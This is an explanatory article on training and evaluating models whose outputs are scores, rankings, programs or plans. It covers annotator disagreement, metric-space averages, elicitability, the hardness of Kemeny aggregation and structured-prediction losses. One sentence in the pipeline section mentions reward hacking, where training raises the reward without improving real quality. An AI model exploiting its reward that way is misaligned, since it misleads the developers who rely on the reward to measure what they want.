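# Supervising structured and continuous model outputs when no single correct answer exists

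## What changes when answers are not simply right or wrong

Supervised learning trains a model on labeled examples. In the textbook case, the labels are categories, such as "spam" and "not spam" for emails. Each of the model's answers either matches the label or doesn't, and its accuracy is the share that match. When three people label the same email and two of them call it spam, a majority vote decides the label.

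Many of the outputs people now want from language models aren't simply right or wrong. Some are numbers on a scale, such as scores. Others are structured outputs, which are made of related parts, such as rankings, trees, programs, travel plans, essays and chains of reasoning steps. Answers of either kind can be nearly right. Often several quite different answers are equally good, so nobody could write a complete answer key even with unlimited time.

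### Where exact matching breaks down

Annotators often give the same output different scores. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) asked five annotators to compare a model's next turn in a conversation with one written by a professional writer. All five gave the same score on only about a quarter of the items, and their average Cohen's kappa was 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators disagreed even with careful instructions in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), where they had half an hour of training, a written scoring guide and a reference answer worth five points. Pairs of them agreed exactly only 52.2% of the time and were more than two points apart 17.1% of the time. Exact matching also ignores how far off a score is, so if the right score is 4, a 3 and a 1 count as equally wrong.

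Exact-match scoring works even worse for rankings because there are so many possible orders. Five documents can be ordered in 120 ways, and ten in 3,628,800. A ranking of ten documents with only the last two swapped scores zero, the same as a completely reversed ranking.

Exact matching gives no credit to programs that are nearly right, or to correct programs that differ from the reference. It rejects a function that fails only on an empty list, and also a flawless function that uses different variable names and a loop where the reference uses recursion. With three-day plans for visiting Rome, it would reject one whose only mistake is scheduling a museum on its closing day, and another that visits the same places as the reference in a different order and is just as good.

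Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023), in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, point out that majority voting can fail as the number of possible labels grows, because it becomes likely that every annotator gives a different label, leaving no majority. They instead give partial credit by measuring how far apart two labels are. In one of their examples, three people translate the same Urdu sentence into English, and no two translations match exactly. Two of them say almost the same thing, that Hamas and Israel should make peace to end the bloodshed, and are 0.43 apart on a standard translation measure. The third ends in nonsense and is 0.86 and 0.88 from the others. These distances separate the two good translations from the bad one, whereas exact matching would have treated all three as unrelated.

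### Distances between answers

A metric is a rule that gives the distance between any two outputs. The distance is zero when the outputs are the same and positive when they differ. It is the same in both directions, and going through a third output is never shorter than going directly (the triangle inequality). A set with such a rule is a metric space. Exact matching is a crude metric that puts any two different outputs at distance 1.

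For scores the natural metric is the absolute difference, so that 4 is one away from 3 and three away from 1.

A common way to compare rankings is the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite order. The rankings A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D disagree only about B and C, so their distance is 1. Reversing the first ranking flips all six pairs, so the distance between it and its reverse is 6. Ten items make 45 pairs, so a ten-item list that is correct except for its last two items being swapped has a distance of 1 from the correct list, out of a possible 45.

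The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. For example, "plan" is one edit from "plane".

A rule can meet all these conditions and still measure the wrong thing. Counting edits, for example, treats changing "<" to "<=" in a program as a single small difference, though it may break the program, and treats renaming a variable throughout as dozens of differences, though the program still does the same thing. Similar problems arise in ordinary prose. When Subasic and colleagues compared automatic measures with human ratings of whether two replies had the same content, measures of word overlap correlated with the ratings at only 0.24 to 0.34. A comparison of embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents meaning, reached 0.58. Braylan and colleagues leave the choice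 of distance to whoever sets the task, and suggest starting from the measure that people already use to evaluate it. They are not strict about the formal conditions. An asymmetric measure can be fixed by averaging its two directions, and they think it unclear how much the triangle inequality matters in practice.

### From distance to training

A loss function assigns a number to a prediction and a label, with larger numbers for worse predictions. Training aims at a low expected loss, the average loss over all cases, weighted by how likely each one is. *Lifting Weak Supervision To Structured Prediction* (Vishwakarma, Roberts and Sala, 2022) defines it for any metric space as the expected value of d(f(x), y)², where f(x) is the model's prediction for input x, y is the label and d is the metric. The same formula covers rankings, graphs and points on a sphere.

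Which answer is best depends on the loss function. Suppose annotators give an essay a 2 half the time and a 4 the other half. Under exact matching, predicting 3 is always wrong and has an expected loss of 1, while predicting 2 has an expected loss of only 0.5. Under squared distance, predicting 3 is better because its expected loss is 1, while predicting 2 has an expected loss of 2.

Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model in training a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt.

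The simplest way to train a policy is to fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are responses that somebody has judged worth imitating. The usual loss is next-token cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token in the demonstration. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. This is still exact matching, applied one token at a time. If the demonstrated score is "4", a model that puts 60% on "4" and 40% on "3" has the same loss as one that puts the other 40% on "1". Cross-entropy works better when a prompt has several good answers. If different people demonstrate different answers, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer appears.

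In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses that are then scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The aim is a high expected reward, which is the average score across prompts and the policy's responses to them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts this with fine-tuning, which adjusts the model token by token towards a particular response. Reinforcement learning scores the response as a whole and can also push the model away from bad ones. This helps a great deal with plans and essays, since recognising the better of two plans is easier than writing the ideal one. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts far from its starting point, because the reward only approximates what they want.

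Sometimes a program can supply the reward by running tests on code or checking a final number. Where no program can, developers use a reward model or a judge. A reward model is trained on human or AI ratings or comparisons to score outputs. For comparisons, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which relates the gap between two scores to the chance that people prefer one response to the other. A judge is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare outputs, sometimes using a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the early pattern in 2022. Its developers fine-tuned on roughly 10,000 demonstrations, trained a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

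### Error and plurality

Labels differ either because someone made a mistake (error) or because several answers are good and people chose different ones (plurality). In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) trace error to carelessness, misread instructions and technical problems with the annotation software. Better training or design can fix these problems, but not plurality, which comes from ambiguous tasks and differences between people. Plank had earlier called plurality "human label variation" in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), avoiding "disagreement" because that word implies that the views cannot all be valid.

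In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual annotators' votes in two datasets of paired responses. Leaving aside ties and cases where everyone's preference was slight, annotators favoured opposite responses in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. The most common was length, at 38% and 44% respectively. For example, annotators disagreed over two answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. About a fifth of the disagreements came from vague prompts. One such prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described itself as a server, and the other printed a command prompt, ready for input.

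Mistakes played a part in 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. But that category covers flaws in the responses that some annotators missed or weighed differently, so it only roughly indicates how often the annotators themselves made mistakes. The three researchers who categorized the disagreements also agreed only moderately, with kappas just under 0.6. Even so, taste and ambiguity account for so many of the disagreements that treating them all as noise seems wrong for this kind of data.

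Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used a language model to sort short English queries from real users. It classed 26,070 as open-ended, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and 8,817 as having a single valid answer. Subasic and colleagues contrast an open-ended question, who makes the best Caesar salad, with a task-centred one, how to make a Caesar salad. They had GPT-4o respond twice to each of 100 open-ended questions and 100 turns from their own task-centred conversations. The paired answers had similar content 74% of the time for the open-ended questions and 93% for the task-centred turns. They think these figures understate the true consistency, since sampling from a model adds randomness. It seems at least as likely that the figures overstate it, because Jiang and colleagues found that models repeat themselves heavily on open-ended prompts, so two answers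 from one model probably vary less than answers from two people would.

Averaging scores reduces random error. Suppose an essay has a true score of 4 and each annotator is typically off by one point, in no particular direction. If their errors are independent, the average of 25 scores is typically off by only 0.2. Averaging does not remove a bias that annotators share, and Braylan and colleagues warn that combining labels can even amplify it.

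Under plurality, there may be no true answer for the average to approach. A compromise between a beach holiday and a mountain holiday is not a good holiday, and averaging the two necklace answers gives a reply of about 200 words that may please neither group. Picking a winner by majority avoids the bad compromise but discards the other good answers, so Braylan and colleagues treat a large space of equally valid responses as a reason not to combine labels at all. Averaging people's ratings of one fixed answer is less risky than averaging the answers themselves, because the mean rating still measures how much people like that answer overall, even if it hides an even split between those who love it and those who hate it.

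All this assumes that we can tell errors from disagreement between valid answers, which is hard with real labels. *VariErr NLI* (2024) asked annotators to explain their labels and then check them, and found that the field lacked both a theory and a workable procedure for separating the two.

### The supervision pipeline

Supervision begins with collecting labels. A source is anything that supplies a label, whether a human annotator, a heuristic program, a model or a judge. Decisions at this stage are hard to undo. For example, MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally came with only combined labels, and Zhang and colleagues needed help from the datasets' creators to publish the individual votes.

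Developers must next combine the labels into one training target, or a deliberate spread of several. In a metric space, the counterpart of the ordinary average is the Fréchet mean, the point with the smallest total squared distance to the labels. When some sources are better than others, developers can fit a label model, which statistically estimates each source's reliability without knowing the true answers. Vishwakarma and colleagues use such estimates to give reliable sources more weight. Training then uses the combined label, called a pseudolabel, in place of a true label.

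Developers then train the policy using either a loss based on the target or a reward built from the labels. They may repeat the process. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes collecting new human feedback on the updated model's responses and using it to refine the reward model.

The last step is to check whether training improved the outputs, because it can raise the reward without raising the quality the reward was meant to measure, a failure known as reward hacking. An independent check needs its own labels and is least reliable where people disagree. When Subasic and colleagues tested a language-model judge on a five-point scale, it matched the annotators' most common score 63% of the time when all five annotators agreed and 34% of the time when only two did.

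## Averaging labels that are not categories

Suppose five annotators score an essay out of ten and give it 2, 2, 3, 8 and 10. The average score is 5, the middle score is 3 and the most common score is 2. Each is the single prediction with the lowest total loss over the five scores under a different loss function.

| Prediction | Squared loss | Absolute loss | Exact-match loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101 | 15 | 3 |
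| 3 | 76 | 14 | 4 |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 5 |

Total squared loss is lowest when the prediction is the mean of the scores. Its slope is twice the sum of the differences between the prediction and each score, and that sum is zero at the mean. Total absolute loss is lowest at the median. Raising the prediction slightly increases the loss by the same small amount for every score below it and decreases the loss by that amount for every score above it, so the best prediction has as many scores above it as below. Exact-match loss counts the scores that differ from the prediction, so it is lowest at the mode, the most common score.

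### What a loss elicits

A loss elicits a summary of the label distribution, such as the mean, if predicting that summary minimises the expected loss. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out the theory. It uses the term scoring function for the loss S(x, y), where x is the prediction and y is the label. A scoring function is consistent for a summary if, for every distribution of labels, no other prediction has a lower expected loss than the summary. It is strictly consistent if every other prediction has a higher expected loss. A summary is elicitable if at least one scoring function is strictly consistent for it.

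Many losses can elicit the same summary. Take any strictly convex (bowl-shaped) function φ, draw its tangent line at the prediction x, and measure the gap between φ and that line at the label y:

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

Every loss of this form elicits the mean, and φ(x) = x² gives the ordinary squared loss. Other losses elicit percentiles. If the loss penalizes each point of underprediction nine times as heavily as each point of overprediction, the best prediction is the 90th percentile.

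Gneiting shows what happens when the loss and the summary don't match. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, a "statistician" who knew exactly how the price behaved predicted its true mean each day, while an "optimist" always predicted 5 and a "pessimist" always predicted 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the statistician had by far the lowest squared error. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist did best when each error was divided by the forecast. The statistician lost on absolute error because the price was usually low and occasionally very high, so its median was less than half its mean. Predicting the median instead cut the absolute error to 0.86.

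*Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer, 2023), a guide for actuaries, recommends first deciding which summary to predict, then choosing a loss consistent for it.

Some summaries have no such loss. If two distributions share the same value of an elicitable summary, any mixture of them must have that value too. Variance does not meet this condition, because a group that always gives a 2 and a group that always gives a 4 each have zero variance, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 1. No single loss can therefore train a model to predict annotator disagreement, as measured by variance. Instead, the model can simply predict the mean and the mean of the squares, and the variance can be calculated from them.

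The mode is harder to elicit. Exact-match loss elicits it on a scale of whole numbers. On a continuous scale, such as a slider, two annotators almost never pick exactly the same point, so the mode is the point where the probability density is highest. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) proves that no loss elicits this mode in general, even if the density is continuous and has only one peak.

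The proof starts with an almost flat density with a slight peak at some point p. A loss that elicits the mode must give p a lower expected loss than another point q. If the slight peak is at q instead, q must have the lower expected loss. As both peaks flatten, the two densities approach the same flat density, so p and q must have equal expected loss under it. This equality holds for flat densities over every interval that contains both points, and the rest of the proof shows that the loss then cannot depend on the prediction.

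Unlike the variance, the mode can't be calculated from any finite set of well-behaved elicitable summaries, as Dearborn and Frongillo (2018) show in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*. A common substitute is to count a prediction as correct if it falls within some tolerance of the label, such as one point. This elicits the midpoint of the interval of that width that holds the most probability, but the midpoint is hard to estimate from a sample. In a simulation they describe, which used a distribution with two peaks, the estimate landed nearer the higher peak in at most 438 of 1,000 trials for each of the six tolerances tested.

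Choosing a loss therefore also determines which answer counts as correct. With enough training on essays like the one above, a model would predict 5 under squared loss and 3 under absolute loss, and neither prediction would be a mistake. People who object that no annotator gave the essay a 5 are objecting to the use of squared loss.

### Means and medians in any metric space

Taking a mean requires adding the labels, which works for scores but not for rankings or programs. The two definitions based on loss need only distances, so they work for all three. Let y₁, …, yₘ be the labels, d the metric and z any possible output, whether or not anyone submitted it.

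Fréchet mean: the z with the smallest d(z, y₁)² + … + d(z, yₘ)²

Fréchet median: the z with the smallest d(z, y₁) + … + d(z, yₘ)

For a distribution of labels, the expected value replaces the sum. These formulas again give 5 and 3 for the essay scores when the metric is the absolute difference.

Shin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Universalizing Weak Supervision*, treat both formulas as a generalised majority vote, which picks the output with the smallest average distance to the labels. Users can choose to square the distance. Several familiar rules are special cases. For categories under exact matching, the total distance is the number of labels that differ from z, so the winner is the most common label. Squaring changes nothing here, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. For numbers with squared differences, the winner is the arithmetic mean. For rankings with the Kendall tau distance,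 it is the ranking chosen by Kemeny's rule, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959. For strings of equal length, a natural choice is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. The median then takes the most common character at each position.

All these versions count each label equally. Developers can also multiply each distance by a weight to favour reliable sources or training examples similar to a new input. *Theoretical and Practical Analysis of Fréchet Regression via Comparison Geometry* (Kimura and Bondell, 2025) analyses regression methods that weight examples by this similarity.

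Squaring the distance and changing the metric are the same kind of decision. Schötz (2025) points out in *Transformed Fréchet Means for Robust Estimation in Hadamard Spaces* that the square root of a metric is also a metric. The median under d is therefore the mean under √d.

### Averaging three rankings

Three annotators rank responses A, B and C. Two submit ABC and the third submits BCA. There are only six possible rankings, so the distances between them are easy to list.

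| Ranking | Kendall tau distance to ABC | Kendall tau distance to BCA | Total distance to the three votes | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| BAC | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| BCA | 2 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| ACB | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| CAB | 2 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| CBA | 3 | 1 | 7 | 19 |

The median is ABC, with a total distance of 2. The mean is BAC, which nobody submitted, with a total squared distance of 3, compared with 4 for ABC.

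The mean ranking here works like an average of numbers. Swapping A and B turns ABC into BAC, and then swapping A and C turns BAC into BCA, so the three rankings lie on a path. If we number them 0, 1 and 2 in that order, the votes are at 0, 0 and 2. Their median is 0, which is ABC, and their mean is two-thirds, which rounds to 1, the position of BAC. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) proves that the mean ranking is always this rounded average when the votes lie along a path on which no pair of items swaps more than once.

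Whether ABC or BAC is the better training target depends on why the annotators disagreed. The Mallows model assumes that there is a true order and that the probability of an annotator submitting a given ranking falls exponentially with its distance from that order. The Kemeny median is the maximum-likelihood estimate under this model, as *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026) notes, so ABC is the best guess if the model holds. If the annotators have different tastes, the case for BAC is stronger. It differs from each annotator's ranking by one swap, whereas ABC matches two of the rankings exactly but reverses two of the third's three pairwise comparisons.

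The result also depends on the metric. The Ulam distance is the smallest number of items that must move to turn one ranking into another. Moving A to the end turns ABC into BCA, so these two are only 1 apart. ABC then has a total squared distance of 1 and BAC still has 3, so ABC is both the mean and the median.

### When the average is not unique

Suppose two labels lie at the north and south poles of a sphere of radius 1, with distances measured along the surface. Every point on the equator is π/2 from both labels, which gives the smallest possible total squared distance, about 4.9, compared with about 9.9 at either pole. The Fréchet mean is therefore the whole equator. The median is even less informative, because the distances from any point to the two poles add up to π, making every point on the sphere a median.

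This can matter in practice because embeddings scaled to length one lie on a sphere. Nearly opposite labels also cause trouble because their mean is unique but unstable. If one label moves slightly off its pole, the mean is a single point on or very near the equator, on the side the label moved toward. If the label moves the other way, the mean jumps to the opposite side. *On the existence and non-existence of centres of mass on Hilbert spheres* (2026) shows that the mean is unique if all the labels lie within a cap whose radius is less than a quarter of the way round the sphere. It also shows that a mean may not exist on an infinite-dimensional sphere, although at least one always exists on a finite-dimensional sphere.

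*Medians and means in Riemannian geometry* (2011) reports a similar result for the median, which is unique if the points lie within a cap half that size and are not all on one great circle.

Spaces of non-positive curvature are better behaved. In these, triangles are at least as thin as flat triangles with the same side lengths. They include ordinary flat space, hyperbolic space, tree-shaped spaces and a space that biologists use to compare evolutionary trees. Any two points u and v have a midpoint w such that, for every label y,

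d(y, w)² ≤ ½d(y, u)² + ½d(y, v)² − ¼d(u, v)²

If u and v were two different means, they would have the same total squared distance to the labels. Summing this inequality over the labels would give w a smaller total, which is impossible, so there is only one mean. The argument relies on squared distances, so it doesn't work for the median. Kim, Park and Bhattacharya (2025) note in *Robust Estimation in metric spaces* that in these spaces the medians either coincide or form a single segment, as they do for numbers. If two annotators give 2 and 4, every number from 2 to 4 is a median.

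Only finitely many rankings are possible, so a best one always exists, but ties are common. If three annotators submit ABC, BCA and CAB, each has a total distance of 4 and no ranking does better. For two annotators, Madarasi (2026) notes in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* that the Kemeny medians are all the rankings that keep the order of every pair on which the two agree. If one ranking is the reverse of the other, every possible ranking is a median, and a program that returns just one has chosen arbitrarily.

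### Outliers and numbers of labels

If the annotator who gave the essay a 10 had typed 100 by mistake, the mean would have risen from 5 to 23, while the median would have stayed at 3. Schötz explains this by how strongly each label pulls on the average. The pull grows in proportion to distance when distances are squared, so one distant label can outweigh many close ones, but every label pulls equally hard when they are not squared.

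One compromise between the mean and the median raises distances to a power between 1 and 2. Another, the Huber loss, squares short distances but grows only linearly for long ones. A single corrupt label can drag the mean arbitrarily far. Schötz proves that, in non-positively curved spaces, averages in which a label's pull levels off with distance have a breakdown point of one half, meaning that about half the labels must be corrupt to have the same effect.

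The median can still jump when annotators are almost evenly split. Suppose 51 annotators give an essay a 2 and 50 give it a 9. The median is 2, but it becomes 9 if one annotator switches from 2 to 9. The mean only rises from 5.47 to 5.53.

The same thing happens with rankings. In an example from *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023), changing less than 5% of the distribution of votes was enough to reverse more than half the pairs in the Kemeny median. A small change could completely reverse the median when voters were almost indifferent between all the items, but it took a large change to move it when nearly everyone agreed. So the median protects well against a few wild errors, but not against small changes in a population with divided tastes.

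The average of a set of labels tends to get closer to the population mean as more labels are added. Kim and colleagues give the standard result for the Fréchet mean in non-positively curved spaces whose curvature also has a lower limit. If σ² is the expected squared distance from a label to the population mean, the expected squared error of the average of n labels is at most σ²/n. Quadrupling the number of labels therefore halves the bound on the typical error, as with ordinary numbers.

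This bound gives little information about rare, large errors, which are a particular problem when the labels have heavy tails (extreme values are fairly common). To limit these errors, Kim and colleagues split the labels into blocks, take the mean of each block, and then take the Fréchet median of those means. Suppose there are 20 blocks, and each block's mean has at most a 10% chance of being more than some distance ε from the truth. Their theorem implies that the median has at most about a 0.2% chance of being more than 1.34ε away, because more than 40% of the block means would have to be more than ε away. In general, the chance of a large error falls exponentially with the number of blocks.

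Schötz instead changes which average is estimated. If the variance is infinite, no method can estimate the ordinary mean at the usual rate, with the error shrinking in proportion to 1/√n. But averages based on a power between 1 and 2 do reach that rate in non-positively curved spaces. So does the Fréchet median, provided the labels are not concentrated along a single line or something similar. These averages generally differ from the ordinary mean, so a developer has to want one of them rather than an estimate of the mean.

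Neither method matters much when five annotators score essays out of ten, because no score can be very far from the others. Both are more useful for quantities with no upper limit, such as estimated project costs. The geometry of the space can also change how quickly the sample mean converges. Schötz notes that convergence is slower than usual in some spaces, while in others the mean of a finite sample has a positive chance of equalling the population mean exactly.

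### Finding the best ranking or string

Kemeny's rule is easy to apply to three items but can be very hard with many. Counting votes for each pair of items shows why. In the example with votes ABC, ABC and BCA, a majority puts A above B, A above C and B above C, and all three majorities fit the ranking ABC. On each pair, any ranking disagrees with at least as many annotators as there are in the minority. It disagrees with more only when it goes against the majority, and the number of extra disagreements equals the majority's lead.

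If the votes are ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No ranking can agree with all three majorities, so Kemeny's rule has to find a ranking for which the overruled majorities have the smallest total margin. With hundreds of items, the votes may contain a huge number of overlapping cycles, and breaking one affects others.

Finding the best ranking is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every input and most computer scientists think none exists. Peters (2026) reviews the earlier proofs in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*. A 1989 proof covered the general case. In 2001, Dwork and colleagues showed that the problem is hard for four rankings or any larger even number, and later work covered odd numbers from seven up. Odd numbers are more difficult to handle because they never produce tied pairs, which the earlier proofs relied on.

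In July 2026, Peters settled the case of three rankings, which had been open for 25 years. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof in about four hours, building on its own earlier proof for five rankings and on notes from Claude Fable 5. Peters simplified the proof with the models' help and verified the construction in the proof checker Lean. Madarasi independently proved the same result and also showed that, with three rankings, even checking whether a proposed ranking is the best is hard. Kemeny's rule is therefore hard to compute for any fixed number of rankings that is three or more.

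These are worst-case results, and agreement among annotators makes the problem much easier. Madarasi notes that if more than two-thirds of them agree on the order of every pair, the pairwise majorities fit together into one ranking. If the majorities instead formed a cycle of three items, each annotator's ranking could agree with at most two of the three links, so average support for the links couldn't exceed two-thirds. Short lists are also manageable, because a computer can try every order of ten items.

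For long lists, a polynomial-time algorithm can get as close to the smallest total distance as the user likes, though it may be too slow to be practical. A quicker option is to minimise the total number of places the items move, which is called Spearman's footrule. The resulting ranking has at most twice the smallest possible Kendall tau total. An algorithm in *A Scalable and Unified Framework to Weighted Rank Aggregation* (2026) lowers that factor to about 1.9 and is nearly as fast as sorting a list.

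Which cases are hard depends on the metric. Under the Ulam distance, the exact median of three rankings is easy to compute. But Azgor, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ulam Rank Aggregation Is Hard to Approximate for Four Rankings* that with four rankings, it is NP-hard to find a ranking whose total distance to them is within about 3% of the minimum.

Strings, such as sentences or programs, raise similar problems. Finding the median string under edit distance is NP-hard, even if the strings contain only two different characters, according to *On Complexity of 1-Center in Various Metrics* (2021). An exact method exists for any fixed number of strings, but its running time for m strings of length n grows as 2ᵐnᵐ, which is about 8 billion steps for three strings of 1,000 characters and about 32 quadrillion for five.

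### Choosing the best submitted label

A simple alternative is to pick the submitted label with the smallest total distance to the others. With m labels, this takes only m(m − 1)/2 distance calculations, and it works in any metric space. *Approximating the Median under the Ulam Metric* (Chakraborty, Das and Krauthgamer, 2020) gives the standard proof that the chosen label's total distance is at most twice the smallest possible.

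Let z be the true median, and let y be the submitted label closest to it. For any label yᵢ, the triangle inequality gives

d(y, yᵢ) ≤ d(y, z) + d(z, yᵢ)

Since y is the closest label to z, d(y, z) is no larger than d(z, yᵢ), so by the triangle inequality d(y, yᵢ) is at most 2d(z, yᵢ). Summing over all the labels, y's total distance to them is at most twice z's. The best submitted label has a total distance no larger than y's, so the same limit applies to it.

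The same argument works for the Fréchet mean if z is the mean and both sides are squared before summing. Each squared distance from the submitted label closest to z is at most four times the corresponding squared distance from z, so the best submitted label has at most four times the smallest possible total squared distance. In the ranking example, the best submitted label is ABC, whose total squared distance is 4. The optimum is 3, so the limit is 12.

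The guarantee is stronger when there are few labels. Averaging the totals of all m submitted labels, instead of considering only the label closest to z, tightens the factors to 2(1 − 1/m) and 4(1 − 1/m), or about 1.33 and 2.67 with three labels. The guarantee depends on the triangle inequality, though Braylan and colleagues doubted that the inequality matters much in practice. Without it, the best submitted label could be arbitrarily worse than the best possible output.

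Three people each copy out a working program and make one typo, each replacing a different character. The original program is one edit from each copy, so its total distance to the labels is 3. Each copy is two edits from both of the others, so its total is 4. The best submitted label's total distance is 1.33 times the original's, which is the limit for three labels. Even so, every submitted program contains a typo, and nobody submitted the correct original.

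### When the average of good answers is bad

Suppose people are asked for a number whose square is 4, and half say 2 and half say −2. All of them are right, but the mean of their answers is 0, which is wrong. The median doesn't solve this, because every number from −2 to 2 has the same total distance to the answers. A model trained on these labels with squared loss would learn to predict roughly 0, and more labels would only bring its prediction closer to 0.

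The main weakness of averaging is that an output with a small total distance from the labels is central, but may not be good or even valid. Any order of the same items is still a valid ranking, but most structured outputs have parts that must fit together. For example, one correct program may number the items in a list from 0 and another from 1. A program that combines the loop from the first with the indexing from the second could skip an item or crash.

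Even a median chosen by clear majorities can be invalid. Suppose three friends planning a trip can afford only two of three luxuries, a smart hotel, a fancy dinner and first-class train tickets. One chooses the hotel and the dinner, another the hotel and the train, and the third the dinner and the train. Each plan is within budget, but each luxury has two votes out of three, so voting on each one separately selects all three, which they can't afford.

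If the distance between plans is the number of luxuries on which they differ, this unaffordable plan is the Fréchet median. It is 1 away from each friend's plan, for a total of 3, while each friend's plan is 2 away from each of the other two, for a total of 4. The typo example has the same distances, but its central output was the only correct program, whereas the central output here is the only one of the four plans that breaks the budget. A method that uses only distances therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

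If a program can check the budget or run the code, one remedy is to search only among valid outputs, though this can make the search harder. Azgor and colleagues point out that, for any fixed number of rankings, the median is easy to find if it can be any string of items, including one that repeats some and omits others. Requiring it to be a proper ranking makes the problem hard with four rankings. Choosing the best submitted label takes less computation, and the result is valid whenever all the labels are. This would keep the friends within their budget but leave a typo in the program.

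## Loss functions for structured outputs

A model that tags each word of a 20-word sentence with one of ten parts of speech has 10²⁰ possible outputs. No computer can go through them all for every training example, so any practical loss function has to avoid doing so.

Most methods give every possible output z a score s(z) for the input x and predict the output with the highest score. The goal is a low task loss L(z, y), such as the distance between the prediction z and the label y. But a small change to the scores usually doesn't change which output scores highest, so the task loss stays the same and gradient descent has no gradient to use. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, which changes gradually with the scores.

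A surrogate is consistent for a task loss if minimising it, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, leads to the best possible predictor. For each input, the best predictor returns the summary that the task loss elicits:

f*(x) = the z with the smallest expected L(z, y), given x

### Likelihood

Lafferty and colleagues introduced the conditional random field in 2001. It turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the label:

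loss = log Σ exp(s(z)) − s(y)

The sum over every possible output z is manageable if the score is itself a sum of small parts. In the standard model for sequences, these parts are scores for each word's tag and for each pair of neighbouring tags. By a formula in Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017), *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, the tagging example needs 20 × 10 + 19 × 100 = 2,100 such scores. A program can then work from left to right, storing for each tag of the current word the total of exp(score) over all the partial taggings that end in that tag. Each move to the next word combines ten stored totals with ten new tags, so the whole sum takes about 1,900 steps. This shortcut may no longer work if distant words affect each other's scores.

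With enough data and flexible scores for every output, the model learns the true probabilities. The usual predictor then returns the most probable output whatever the task loss, which can be a poor choice. Suppose an essay's score is 1 with probability 40%, 4 with probability 30% and 5 with probability 30%. Predicting 1, the most probable score, gives an expected absolute error of 2.1, while predicting 4 gives 1.5.

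Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2019), in *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates*, point out that conditional random fields with this prediction rule are in general not consistent for any specific loss. They keep the same training but change the prediction step to return the output with the smallest expected loss under the model. This is consistent for any task loss that splits into the same parts as the scores. One such loss is the share of wrong tags, and picking the most probable tag for each word separately minimises its expected value. This prediction requires only the probability of each tag for each word, and the model that minimises the expected training loss gives those probabilities correctly, even though the tags may depend on each other in ways the model leaves out.

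### Margins

Structural support vector machines bring the task loss into training:

loss = max over z of [L(z, y) + s(z)] − s(y)

The margin-rescaled structured hinge loss is zero only if the label outscores every other output by at least that output's task loss, which measures its distance from the label. If the label is 4 and the task loss is the absolute difference, 4 must outscore 3 by at least one point and 1 by at least three.

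Computing the loss requires finding only the output with the highest combined score and distance. For tagging, the left-to-right method works again, with maximums in place of sums. For task losses that do not split into parts, the search can be much harder.

The margin loss is never smaller than the task loss of the model's prediction. The prediction scores at least as high as the label, so its distance from the label plus its score, minus the label's score, is at least that distance. The margin loss is the maximum of this quantity over all outputs, so it is at least as large. Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2021) warn in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* that minimising the margin loss need not minimise the task loss, because the bound is generally far from tight.

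An example with three labels and exact matching shows the problem. Label A is correct with probability 40%, and B and C with probability 30% each. If all the scores are equal, the margin loss is 1 whichever label is correct. Raising A's score by t, for t up to 1, reduces the loss to 1 − t when A is correct and increases it to 1 + t otherwise. The expected loss rises from 1 to 0.4(1 − t) + 0.6(1 + t) = 1 + 0.2t. No other change to the scores reduces it either, so training leaves the three labels tied even though A is the most likely.

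Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that, with more than two outputs, the margin loss can be consistent only if the task loss is a metric and, for any three outputs, some single output lies on a shortest route between each pair of them. Exact matching doesn't meet the second condition. Neither does the share of wrong tags when there are more than two tags, so the margin loss is inconsistent in the tagging example. The squared difference between scores isn't a metric, because it is 4 between 1 and 3, but the squared differences from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 add up to only 2.

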